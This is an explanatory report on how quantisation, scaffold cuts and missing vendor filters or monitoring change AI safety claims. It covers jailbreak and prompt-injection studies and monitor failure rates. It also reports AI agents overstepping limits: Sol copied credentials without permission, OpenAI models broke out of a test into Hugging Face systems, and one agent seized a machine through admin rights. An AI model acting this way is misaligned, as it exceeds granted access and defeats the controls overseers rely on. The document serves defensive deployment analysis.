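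Quantisation errors depend on the method and group size, so two audits of "the 4-bit version" of the same model can disagree. For Llama 3.2 3B with AWQ, Kadadekar found a 23-point fall in refusals, while Kaya found no clear change in compliance. The two audits used different AWQ copies of the model, and Kadadekar tested plain harmful requests while Kaya tested jailbreaks.

Model size probably matters as well. In Kadadekar's AWQ results, refusals fell by 62 points in a model with 1 billion weights, 23 points with 3 billion, and 16 points with 7 billion. Hong and colleagues' 4-bit model, with 13 billion weights, stayed within 5 points. The tests and model families differed, but *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also cites research in which larger models behaved more consistently across methods. A flagship may therefore tolerate 4 bits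 better than a clinic's small model. The largest model in these safety comparisons had 13 billion weights.

Some of the most alarming figures come from methods that also train the model. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with a Llama 2 chat model whose attack success rate was 0.3 per cent. After QLoRA, which combines quantisation with fine-tuning, the rate was 42.3 per cent at 4 bits and 41.7 per cent at 8 bits, even though the training data was harmless. Because these two rates are so close, the fine-tuning was probably the main cause. When the model was trained on ten harmful examples instead, the 4-bit rate reached 85.3 per cent.

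Chen and colleagues tested AWQ, which involves no fine-tuning, by varying how randomly the model picked its words. In the worst setting, the attack success rate was 42.4 per cent at 4 bits, 39.1 per cent at 8 bits and 25.1 per cent for the original. AWQ added 17 points at 4 bits, far less than a comparison with 0.3 per cent would suggest. The 14-point rise at 8 bits is still the main exception to the finding that 8-bit copies are safe substitutes. A deployer who changes the sampling settings should test the compressed copy with those settings.

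### Repairing a compressed model

Engineers can add safety to the goal that guides the rounding. The method that Wee and colleagues propose needs two full-precision models: the safety-trained chat model and the base model from before that training. It minimises this loss:

loss = KL(chat model, compressed model) − 0.75 × KL(base model, compressed model)

The first term pulls the compressed model towards the chat model's word probabilities, and the second pushes it away from the base model's. Each term covers only 500 tokens at a time. The second uses the tokens on which the chat and base models differ most, since safety training probably affected those most.

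Compressing a model with 7 billion weights on one graphics processor took only slightly longer with the new method (about 26 minutes) than with a standard one (22 minutes). On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6 before compression, 57.5 with the best standard method and 60.1 with the new one.

SafetyBench is weak evidence about refusals, however, because a model can identify the safe answer and still give an unsafe one. Kharinaev and colleagues ran it on a Llama 3.1 model that had been deliberately modified to stop refusing requests, and the model scored 73.9, the same as the original. Human raters judged 37 per cent of the modified model's answers to open-ended questions unsafe, compared with 7 per cent of the original's.

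Chen and colleagues measured attacks directly. Their method, Q-resafe, sends the same prompts to the original and compressed models, then trains the compressed model to prefer the original's answers. It updates only the weights that seem most important for safety.

| Share of weights updated | Attack success rate, per cent | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | – |
| 20 per cent | 13.9 | 0.5 |
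| 40 per cent | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| 60 per cent | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| All | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Damage to a small part of the network may be enough to break refusals, but this repair needed more than half of the weights to come close to the original's 0.3 per cent. At 2 bits, 12.4 per cent of attacks still succeeded against the repaired model. For AWQ, Chen and colleagues skipped the training and kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits. This lowered the worst-case rate from 42.4 to 25.0 per cent, level with the original, but lost some of the memory saving.

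Deployers who fine-tune a model before compressing it can repair the safety damage from both steps at once. *Q-realign* (2026) restores safety during 8-bit quantisation. Its fine-tuned models had an average harmful score of 7.64 per cent, about 5 points lower than the best alternative.

Pruned models usually need retraining anyway, so the easiest repair is to include refusals in the retraining data. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, a Qwen model originally refused 97 per cent of unsafe prompts and 51 per cent of harmless ones. Retraining that included safety data restored both kinds of refusal. A method that used no safety data left the model refusing 6 per cent of harmless prompts, an improvement for users, but only 50 per cent of unsafe ones.

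Vendors can also prepare a model for pruning before release. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani (2026) fine-tuned models while gradually removing the neurons that mattered most for safety, which forced the models to rebuild their refusals elsewhere. These models were much harder to break by pruning.

### Copies the vendor never tested

A vendor that publishes its weights has little control over how people compress them. Anyone can make a 4-bit copy with a single command and upload it under the model's name. The clinic's IT contractor might download such a copy because it fits on the back-office computer, without knowing which method or calibration data its maker used.

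Companies that host open models can also change them. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared 31 hosted versions of Llama models, from nine companies, with the weights that Meta had published. The method collects many answers to the same prompts from each, then calculates whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. In the summer of 2024, it flagged several hosted versions, most often those from Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity. Perplexity's versions failed every test.

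A flagged version isn't necessarily less safe, and the test doesn't show whether the host quantised the model, fine-tuned it or changed something else. A host could also compress a model to a commonly accepted level of precision and still pass, because the test allowed for those levels. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) treats each host's version as a separate service and doesn't assume that versions with the same name have identical weights. A buyer who relies on the vendor's refusal scores therefore needs to know the host and the precision as well as the model's name.

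Vendors could reduce the problem by publishing their own 8-bit and 4-bit copies with test results for each. Otherwise, whoever chooses a copy has to test it. Kadadekar suggests a quick screen based on how much compression changes the wording of a model's refusals, especially the opening words. The screen flagged all ten versions that had lost refusals while keeping most of their quality, and rated about two-thirds of the other compressed versions as low risk. But Kadadekar tuned it on the same versions, so it needs recalibrating before being used elsewhere.

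The most direct check is to send the same prompts to the original and the compressed copy and count the changes in each direction. Some answers will change even if the copy is no less safe overall. In Kaya's tests with a supplied opening, 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate. A claim about how often a model refuses should be judged by the net change.

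The clinic's claim that the assistant never tells a patient to change a dose is stricter. One such instruction in the replies to the 300 test messages would disprove it, even if many other replies had become more cautious. The contractor should run those messages through the exact file the clinic will use, and run them again if the clinic replaces the file or moves to another host.

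## What changes when the prompts, tools and agent software are cut down?

A vendor's safety evidence may not apply to a deployment that uses the same model weights with a different scaffold (the prompts, tools and software around the model), because an agent's behaviour depends on both. Some parts of a scaffold limit what the agent can do regardless of the model's output, while others only guide that output. Other parts, such as web access, give the agent ways to do harm, so removing them can make it safer.

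### Which safety claims depend on the scaffold

The table lists six protections in a scaffold and an example of a claim that fails when a deployer removes each one.

| Protection | What it does | Claim that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tells the model how to behave | The agent is as careful as it was in the vendor's tests |
| Confirmation step | Makes the agent wait for a person's approval | Nobody loses money or data without agreeing to the action |
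| Sandbox | Blocks files and networks outside a set area | A mistake can't spread beyond the project folder |
| Permission limits | Allow some actions and forbid others | The agent can read appointments but can't cancel them |
| Undo | Keeps earlier copies of files | Someone can reverse the agent's mistakes |
| Reasoning allowance | Sets how much the model can reason before it acts | The agent spots harmful requests as often as it did in testing |

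A system prompt is a weak protection because it works only if the model follows it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) classifies standing instructions as guidance and argues that mandatory checks need controls that don't depend on the model's choices. It also lists sandboxes and permissions separately, because either can fail while the other works. An agent in a perfect sandbox can still delete the project it is working on, and an approval rule can't contain a program that has already escaped the sandbox.

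OpenAI's coding tool Codex restricts its agent with a sandbox and approval requests. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default sandbox lets the agent write only in the current project and blocks its network access, and the agent must ask before exceeding those limits. A deployer can turn off the approval requests and keep the sandbox, or choose the "full access" setting, which removes both.

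Removing one protection can also weaken another. In Codex, a second model can review risky requests in place of the user, but it checks only actions that already need approval. Many of those are requests to leave the sandbox, so without a sandbox the reviewer has much less to check. The sandbox also stops the agent from changing its own settings folder and the project's version history. Without that protection, a mistake by the agent could destroy the history needed to undo it.

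In July 2026, a handful of users reported that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted their files. Most cases involved Codex running with full access and with neither a sandbox nor automatic review, according to a statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI that Willison (2026) reproduces. The model had tried to redefine $HOME, the setting that points to a user's main folder, to create a temporary folder, and had deleted the main folder by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that two developers had complained of irreversible losses, and that OpenAI called such cases extremely rare.

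The model made the mistake, but it reached the user's main folder because there was no sandbox. A low error rate in the vendor's tests would have been little help to someone with no backup.

### What a deployer keeps when it writes its own prompt

OpenAI made one safety claim less dependent on the scaffold by replacing cautionary prompts with training. In OpenAI's overwriting test, GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, and the two tied on finishing the task without overwriting anything. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5 had its extra cautionary prompt in this comparison. Sol's slightly lower score may still be more useful to a deployer, because it doesn't depend on a prompt that the deployer might leave out.

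Confirmation before risky actions still depends on written instructions. OpenAI puts its confirmation policy in the system message, both in ChatGPT and through its API (which lets other software use a model), and developers can add their own. With this setup, all three GPT-5.6 models scored at least 0.98 on confirming financial transactions and high-stakes messages, and 0.93 or 0.94 on general confirmations.

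A deployer that writes its own prompt therefore keeps some of these claims and loses others.

| Claim | Where the protection is | With the deployer's own prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models avoid overwriting work | Extra prompt | Lost unless the deployer adds similar instructions |
| GPT-5.6 avoids overwriting work | Weights | Mostly kept, but the new prompt could weaken it |
| GPT-5.6 asks before risky actions | OpenAI's system message and training | OpenAI's policy stays in the API, but the deployer's additions need testing |
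| The August models refuse disallowed requests at low reasoning effort | Weights, at the tested setting | Kept for that setting if the new prompt doesn't weaken refusals |

The confirmation claim is weaker for a model that runs on the deployer's own computers, because the vendor no longer supplies the system message and the deployer has to write and update one. OpenAI keeps the policy in its system message partly so it can change the policy quickly when it finds a problem, but a clinic running its own copy of the model wouldn't receive the change.

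A new prompt can also add risk. OpenAI found that Sol was more likely to exceed its instructions when the system prompt stressed persistence. In one internal case, a user asked Sol to keep a job running, and Sol copied login credentials to another machine without permission. A small deployer might well tell its agent to finish every job and not bother staff with questions, which would save time but could weaken the caution OpenAI trained into the model.

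The largest reported effect of a scaffold is in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test to measure how often models attack systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, this rate was more than 99 per cent lower when the models ran with the Codex software and its system prompt than when they ran with the short, generic prompts that OpenAI uses for research.

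This result comes from one vendor and one unusual test, and OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so how much each contributed is unknown. It is still a warning for deployers, because a cheap agent with a two-line prompt may be more like the research setup than like Codex.

### Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

Two early studies show why a refusal score from chat can't simply carry over to an agent. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports results for GPT-4o from the first, *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (Kumar et al., 2024). The model complied with 12 per cent of harmful requests in chat. When it controlled a web browser, it complied with 74 per cent, and with 100 per cent once the researchers combined several attacks. The survey also covers a 2025 study by Chiang and colleagues, in which a web agent failed to refuse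 46.6 per cent of malicious tasks that the same model always refused in chat. These models are old now, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones.

Later work found much smaller effects on ordinary safety questions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models for bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers. One scaffold alternated reasoning with actions, and another had several agents work together. Both lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points.

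The third scaffold, called map-reduce, split each question among several workers and combined their answers. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Splitting the questions may have caused much of the drop, because it removed the multiple-choice options from most of the workers' instructions. Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions and found that the format alone moved most scores by 5 to 20 points. The scaffold may therefore have changed what the test measured more than it changed the models' caution.

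Models also differed widely in ways the averages don't show. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A deployer whose small model can't read a long document in one go might choose map-reduce to save money, but couldn't predict from the average whether its own model's safety score would rise or fall.

Gringras tested answers, but an agent can also act on instructions that an attacker has planted, and the scaffold matters more in some tests of this. In *HarnessSafe* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.3 for safety in OpenAI's Codex and 39.4 in Anthropic's Claude Code. In *ClawSafety* (2026), attackers hid instructions in emails, web pages and the agent's skill files. They succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40.0 per cent of cases with one scaffold and 48.6 per cent with another. For emails alone, the rates were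 45.0 and 62.5 per cent.

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) helps explain such gaps. The researchers had agents work on the same software projects in Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, with setup instructions that pointed to a suspicious source of packages. Claude Code pauses before it runs a command, while Copilot's prompt stresses security.

| Model and package source | Claude Code noticed | Copilot CLI noticed |
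|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, address on the user's own computer | 10 of 10 runs | 9 of 30 runs |
| Claude Sonnet, outside web address | No runs | 10 of 10 runs |

The pause worked better against one attack, and the prompt worked better against the other. A deployer that tested only the first attack might conclude that the prompt was useless and remove it to shorten every request.

A deployer that leaves the vendor's scaffold, where the vendor probably tested the model most, may gain or lose safety and has to test to find out which. *SkillHarm* (2026) found that attackers misled Claude Opus 4.7 much more often in OpenCode, an independent tool, than in Anthropic's Claude Code in one of two settings. But GPT-5.4 was safer in OpenCode than in OpenAI's Codex in both settings.

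The choice of model can still matter more than the choice of scaffold. *Trojan Horse* (2026) planted attacks in software projects and tested them against different combinations of model and scaffold. Changing the model moved the attack success rate by 22 to 31 points, and the study concludes that the model, not the scaffold, determines the outcome. It advises developers to choose a safe model before choosing their tools.

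That advice is sensible for someone choosing between complete products but less helpful to a deployer stripping one down, because most of these studies compare finished scaffolds with each other. Two finished products may have many of the same protections, so swapping one for the other could easily do less harm than removing a sandbox. To learn what a cut does, a deployer needs to run the same tasks with and without the part it plans to remove.

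### Does less reasoning make a model less safe?

OpenAI ran its August safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, so deployers who choose those settings to save money have safety evidence for them. The scores show no general loss of safety. OpenAI reports that Sol's rate of safe replies in long conversations about self-harm rose from 85.6 per cent in the July version to 90.1 per cent in the August version. Its extremism score fell from 96.2 to 90.6 per cent, a difference of about three prompts if the test was the same size in both months. The model's weights also changed between July and August, so neither difference can be attributed to reasoning settings alone.

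Researchers who varied only the reasoning setting got conflicting results, apparently because they gave models different kinds of tasks. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a model had to piece together a harmful goal from information scattered through a long text. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b responded safely 7 per cent of the time at low reasoning effort, 60 per cent at medium and 76 per cent at high. As effort rose, the rate at which it failed to recognise the harmful goal fell from 72.7 to 13.0 per cent.

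*Strong but Brittle* (2025) found that extra reasoning did not help against attacks aimed at the reasoning itself. Two of its attacks on gpt-oss succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time at every setting. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) suggests that extra reasoning may not help because models tend to decide early whether to refuse or comply, and the rest of their reasoning usually sticks to that decision.

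The results suggest that reasoning helps a model notice a hidden danger but has less effect on how it responds to an obvious one. The clinic's assistant may need to notice hidden dangers, such as when a patient mentions kidney disease in one message and asks about painkillers ten messages later. If the clinic reduces reasoning effort, it should include conversations like this in its tests.

More reasoning can also give agents more time to exceed their instructions. OpenAI suspects that Sol's persistence at the highest reasoning settings contributed to its overreach inside the company. In the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face incident, agents with larger reasoning allowances were more likely to exchange information with other agents on an unauthorised message board. The August tests therefore don't cover a deployer that raises the reasoning effort for difficult coding jobs. If a deployer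 lowers it, the agent may be worse at noticing danger but less inclined to work around a restriction.

### When fewer tools make an agent safer

An agent without an email tool is less likely to send a patient's results to the wrong person. Having fewer tools also gives an attacker fewer places to hide instructions. By default, Codex searches a stored index of web pages instead of live pages, which OpenAI says reduces its exposure to planted instructions. In read-only mode, Codex can answer questions about a project but needs approval to edit anything.

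Removing memory can also improve safety. *HarnessSafe* covers attacks that plant an instruction in something the scaffold stores and reuses. In 279 matched cases, the full attack succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers stopped the planted material from persisting, the rate fell to 2.5 per cent, and cleaning it up afterwards brought the rate down to 1.8 per cent. A leaner agent that starts afresh each time could therefore be safer against these attacks than a flagship agent with stored memory.

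Limiting the number of steps may also reduce harm. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested a Qwen coding model in three scaffolds, and in two of them the attack success rate roughly tripled between the first round and the third. An agent that stopped after one round would have had fewer chances to do damage, but would also have finished less of its legitimate work.

Cuts like these work only if the agent can't find a way around them. In the training behind the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models were especially likely to probe their surroundings when an expected tool or internet access was missing or broken. One agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the site didn't offer that option. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights and used them to take control of the machine.

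A deployer that removes a tool should stop assigning jobs that need it and check what the remaining tools can do. For example, an agent without an email tool can still write its own program to send email if it can run any command on a computer with internet access.

### A coding agent, claim by claim

Suppose a vendor sells an open-weight coding model with its own agent software. In the vendor's tests, the agent worked in a sandbox, asked before running any risky command and could search the web. The clinic's IT contractor uses the same weights to maintain the appointment software, but replaces the vendor's agent software with a short script that runs every command the model writes, without a sandbox or a confirmation step. The contractor runs everything on one computer with no network connection.

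The contractor has to disconnect the computer from the network deliberately. In a product like Codex, the sandbox also blocks network access, so removing the sandbox without disconnecting the computer would give the agent more access to the internet.

| Vendor's claim | In the contractor's version |
|---|---|
| The agent can't send patient data over the internet | Holds while the computer stays offline |
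| Instructions on web pages rarely mislead the agent | Irrelevant for live pages, untested for project files |
| The agent can't change files outside the project | Fails |
| A person approves every risky command | Fails |
| Someone can undo the agent's mistakes | Fails unless the contractor keeps a separate backup |
| The agent rarely overwrites a user's work | Needs a new test with the script |
| The agent refuses to write malicious code | Needs a new test with the script |

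The first claim is now stronger than in the vendor's product, because it no longer depends on the sandbox settings or a user's approvals. But it covers only the agent, not the code it writes. If a downloaded library contains hidden instructions, the agent might add a backdoor to the appointment software. Once the contractor copies that software to the clinic's server, the backdoor has the network access that the agent lacked. *Trojan Horse* found that attacks that add backdoors still worked 36 per cent of the time when the researchers reused them on a different agent. The contractor therefore needs to review the code before copying it.

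Removing the confirmation step can greatly increase the risk of harm even if the agent seldom makes mistakes. Suppose the agent attempts a harmful deletion in one task out of 500, and a person reviewing its commands catches nine out of ten of these attempts. Over 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least one harmful deletion is about 18 per cent with the confirmation step (1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰) and 86 per cent without it (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). A reviewer who approves everything out of habit would prevent almost none of these deletions, so the vendor's claim also depends on how carefully people read the requests.

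The sandbox limited what one deletion could destroy. Without it, the agent can change or delete any file that the contractor's account can, including the project's version history. If the contractor kept a backup on a disk and unplugged it before each session, the claim that deletions can be undone would hold again, at least for work up to the last backup.

The two claims that need new tests concern the model's behaviour. The weights are the same, but the vendor measured that behaviour with its own prompt and software. The contractor can make some changes in a copy of the project, run a set of coding tasks through the script and count how often the agent overwrites those changes. The contractor also has to send the test requests for malicious code through the script, because GPT-4o refused far more often in chat than as a browser agent.

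Whether the contractor's version is safer overall depends mostly on what else is on the computer. If the computer holds only the appointment software and the contractor has a backup, the worst deletion would take a day of reinstalling to fix, and patient data is safer than it would be with an online agent. If the computer also holds the clinic's only copy of its patient records, one mistaken command could destroy them all.

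## What is lost without the vendor's filters and monitoring staff?

A model's trained refusals are part of its weights, so a deployer gets them with every copy. The filters that check its answers, the records of who is misusing it and the staff who respond to new attacks are separate from the weights and usually stay with the vendor. A cheaper product may have only some of these separate protections, and a model running on a clinic's back-office computer may have none of them.

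### The layers around a flagship

The table lists the main safeguards around a flagship model, roughly in the order they act on a harmful request. Sandboxes and confirmation steps, which limit what an agent can do, are additional safeguards.

| Layer | What it does | Who runs it | Can it ship with the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Make the model decline harmful requests | Nobody, because they are in the weights | Yes |
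| Activation classifier | Checks the model's internal activity as it writes | Whoever runs the model | Yes, but it fits only one set of weights |
| Text filter | Checks messages and answers | Vendor, cloud platform or deployer | Yes, as a separate program |
| Account review and bans | Find and stop people who keep misusing the model | Whoever holds the accounts and logs | No |
| Incident response | Investigates new attacks and fixes the weakness | Vendor's or platform's staff | Only the fixes, as updates |

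When an activation classifier in GPT-5.6 raises an alert, the system pauses the answer and checks separately whether the content is harmful, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. A customer who uses the model over the internet can't add such a classifier, because the vendor returns only the text and not the model's activations. Anyone can still run a text filter, since it needs only the text.

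Account review deals with people who repeatedly attempt misuse. When an account crosses one of OpenAI's risk thresholds, the company may review it, block more of its requests, or suspend or ban it. Even trained refusals can depend on these reviews. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of hacking requests from accounts the company considers risky. If nobody assesses the accounts, the model receives no signal to be stricter.

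Incident response matters because testers keep finding new weaknesses. In every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one, but UK AISI expects further testing to reveal similar ones. A deployer with a fixed copy of a model and its filters would have only the fixes made before the copy.

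### Luna has fewer filters than Sol and Terra

OpenAI has trained separate activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, but Luna runs without one.

All three models share a two-step monitor for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns one of these subjects. If it does, a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For the first step, Luna has only an updated version of the subject classifier from GPT-5.5. Sol and Terra also have classifiers based on the model's internal activity, and a flag from any classifier sends the conversation to the reasoner.

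OpenAI says it matched safeguards to each model's abilities, so it may have judged that Luna needed less protection. But Luna is still rated High in biology and cybersecurity. A deployer that switches from Sol to Luna to save money loses a safeguard as well as some ability, even if it stays on OpenAI's servers.

OpenAI reports that the monitor caught 94.8 per cent of high-risk test cases in biology and 80.6 per cent in cybersecurity, but doesn't give separate figures for each model. Luna has fewer classifiers that can raise a flag, so the monitor could catch a smaller share of high-risk cases on Luna than on Sol.

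### How much risk does a monitor remove?

A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model gives it and the monitor misses it:

harmful answers that get through = share of prompts the model answers unsafely × share of those answers the monitor misses

On OpenAI's severe biology questions, Sol gave an unsafe answer 5.7 per cent of the time. The biology monitor missed 5.2 per cent of its own test cases. If it missed the same share of Sol's unsafe answers, about 0.3 per cent of the questions would get an unsafe answer past the monitor (0.057 × 0.052). Without the monitor, the rate would be 5.7 per cent, about 19 times as high.

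This calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes that the monitor is no worse at catching answers that got past the model's refusals than at catching other harmful content. An ambiguous request could easily get past both. In the worst case, every prompt the monitor missed would be one that the model also answered, and 5.2 per cent of prompts would still produce a harmful answer that got through, only half a percentage point fewer than without the monitor.

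OpenAI trained the refusals separately from the classifiers to make shared failures less likely, but its figures suggest that checks can still fail together. For biology, the monitor caught 87.7 per cent of cases from the prompt and 89.7 per cent from the answer. If these two checks failed independently, both would miss about 1.3 per cent of cases (0.123 × 0.103). The overall figure was 94.8 per cent, which seems to count a case as caught if either check flags it. That implies both missed 5.2 per cent, four times as many. If the failures of refusals and the monitor overlapped to the same degree, about 1.2 per cent of severe prompts would produce a harmful answer that neither stopped, and removing the monitor would multiply that risk by about five.

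The calculation also assumes that the two tests used similar material. The refusal test drew on synthetic prompts, real use and attacks by human testers. The monitor's test included borderline cases from real use, conversations OpenAI's investigators had picked out, and synthetic examples. Neither set is a sample of ordinary traffic, so 0.3 per cent isn't a forecast of how often customers will see a harmful answer. To measure the combined rate, a vendor would have to send one set of prompts through the whole system and count the harmful answers that got through.

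OpenAI tested its hacking safeguards by applying the best universal jailbreak from its automated search to CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks under the jailbreak, almost the same as its normal score of 83.6 per cent. With the safeguards on, the attack at first succeeded 10.0 per cent of the time. After further fixes it never succeeded, though that result covers only an attack OpenAI already knew about. The filters provided nearly all the protection against this attack, and the trained refusals almost none.

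Filters might also have prevented the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a hacking test. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have done so. The company has an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it fits the CyberGym result.

Account bans reduce risk by limiting how often someone can try. If each harmful request has a 0.3 per cent chance of success and the vendor bans an account after 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 6 per cent (1 − 0.997²⁰). With no limit, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance. Real attempts aren't independent, and a banned user may open another account, but the same filter protects less when nobody acts on its alerts. OpenAI's plans for biology depend on such limits because the company expects an attacker to need repeated help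 over many steps. It therefore worries less about a single bad answer than about somebody who can keep asking.

### One Claude model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic sells one set of weights as two products. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra filters for biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states which version each test used.

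| Test | Version tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Building exploits for known Firefox flaws | Mythos 5.1, safeguards off | 245 working exploits in 250 attempts |
| Harmful requests, no system prompt | Shared model, without production filters | 94.67 per cent harmless replies |
| Harmful requests, with the claude.ai system prompt | Shared model, without production filters | 99.53 per cent harmless replies |
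| Automated attempts to get hacking information | Fable 5.1, safeguards on | Useful answers to 2 of 200 queries |

In Fable 5.1, a classifier based on the model's internal activity screens all traffic and sends anything related to hacking to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead. The filters fired consistently on all of Anthropic's hacking tests, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does.

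That conclusion depends entirely on the filters, so it does not show that the model lacks the capability. Without them, the same weights built a working exploit in 98 per cent of attempts. If Anthropic offered a cheaper Fable without the filters, the hacking results for Mythos would apply to it, rather than the reassuring comparison with Opus 4.8.

Tests of the model's own behaviour carry over more easily between the two products. For the previous pair, announced in June, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deception, and expected Fable 5 to be similar because the underlying model is the same. This inference is sound except for requests that the filters pass to Opus 4.8, which is a different model.

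A system prompt can make harmful replies much rarer. Without one, 5.33 per cent of replies to harmful requests were harmful, compared with 0.47 per cent with the instructions from Anthropic's consumer website. In longer conversations about child safety, the prompt raised the share of appropriate responses from 84 to 100 per cent. The model needlessly refused only 0.34 per cent of harmless requests with the prompt and none without it.

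Anthropic grades these tests strictly, and some of the replies it counted as harmful discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail. Even so, a deployer that buys access through the API and writes its own prompt can't cite the 99.53 per cent figure. Anthropic encourages developers to add their own safety instructions. A good system prompt is probably the cheapest of these protections for a small deployer to replace, although the model still has to follow it.

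### Who can see misuse, and who can stop it?

The same model can have different protection depending on how the deployer buys it.

| How the deployer gets the model | Who can see the conversations | Who can stop misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's API, standard terms | Deployer and vendor | Deployer and vendor |
| Vendor's API, zero data retention | Deployer, and the vendor's automated checks | Deployer and vendor |
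| Amazon's cloud platform | Deployer, and Amazon for some models | Deployer, Amazon and, for some models, the vendor |
| Deployer's own computers or devices | Deployer | Deployer |

Under its standard API terms, OpenAI by default keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days, and they may include prompts and answers. A deployer can label each user's traffic with a safety identifier so that OpenAI can act against one person. If the clinic leaves out these identifiers, OpenAI can't easily separate one abusive patient from the rest, and everyone could lose the assistant.

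Some customers can arrange **zero data retention**, which means the vendor discards each prompt and answer after processing it. Automated checks still run, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the existing ones judge each interaction separately, so they can miss a pattern that shows only across several requests. Staff can't read the conversations, although OpenAI keeps images for review if they may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI's terms make these customers responsible for making sure their users follow its policies.

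Anthropic considers checking interactions one at a time insufficient for its strongest models. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can spread across many sessions and accounts, and that stolen login details are hard to detect without monitoring traffic over time. Anthropic therefore began keeping data for 30 days with Fable 5, and its *Covered Models* applies this rule to every Fable and Mythos model from version 5 onwards, on every platform. Eligible customers can temporarily use zero data retention with the Fable models, but the real-time filters and Anthropic's enforcement still apply.

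OpenAI and Anthropic are both developing a compromise in which automated systems look for patterns in data that the customer controls. In OpenAI's version, its staff learn the type and severity of a problem but can't read the conversations. In Anthropic's, the alerts go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them. A large bank has a security team to review the alerts, but in a small clinic they might go to a receptionist who doesn't know what to do with them.

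**Third-party cloud platforms.** Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many companies' models through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Bedrock generally doesn't store customers' conversations or share them with the companies that made the models. Those companies can't enter the accounts where AWS runs their models. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists some exceptions on storage.

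| Model on Bedrock | What AWS keeps for up to 30 days | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic | Automated systems, and possibly AWS staff if a classifier flags it |
| Most OpenAI models | Traffic that a classifier flags | Automated systems |
| OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models | None under these exceptions | – |
| Claude models older than Fable 5 | None under these exceptions | – |

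AWS doesn't pass the stored conversations to Anthropic or OpenAI, so these vendors may learn less from attacks on Bedrock than from attacks on their own services, unless somebody reports the Bedrock attacks to them. AWS can ask a customer to explain suspicious use and can suspend the customer's access. According to AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS is responsible for incidents in the service itself and customers for incidents on their side.

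A customer that chooses an older or open-weight model on Bedrock therefore gets less monitoring than one that chooses Fable. Some customers may prefer that. When Fable 5 arrived in June, AWS told customers to let it share their data with Anthropic, which required 30 days' retention and human review. InfoQ (2026) noted that firms that had chosen Bedrock to keep their data inside AWS could either accept the new terms or stay on the less capable Opus 4.8. AWS now stores and reviews the data itself.

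Protections can also change when a customer switches models within one family. AWS warns that built-in safety mechanisms vary between model families and even between versions in the same family. A customer that changes the model name in its software may change its filters without noticing.

If a model runs entirely on the clinic's computer or a patient's phone, the vendor has no traffic to check and no account to suspend. The vendor might supply a filter with the model, but the deployer would have to run it and install updates. A contract could require the clinic to send logs to the vendor, but the clinic may have chosen local software to avoid sending them.

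People can also change open weights. An activation classifier built for the original model may work less well after a deployer compresses or fine-tunes that model, since either step can change the internal activity the classifier measures. A text filter doesn't have this problem, but the changed model may write kinds of harmful answers the filter's makers never tested. If the vendor finds a serious weakness after release, it can publish a corrected model, but it can't replace the copies people already have.

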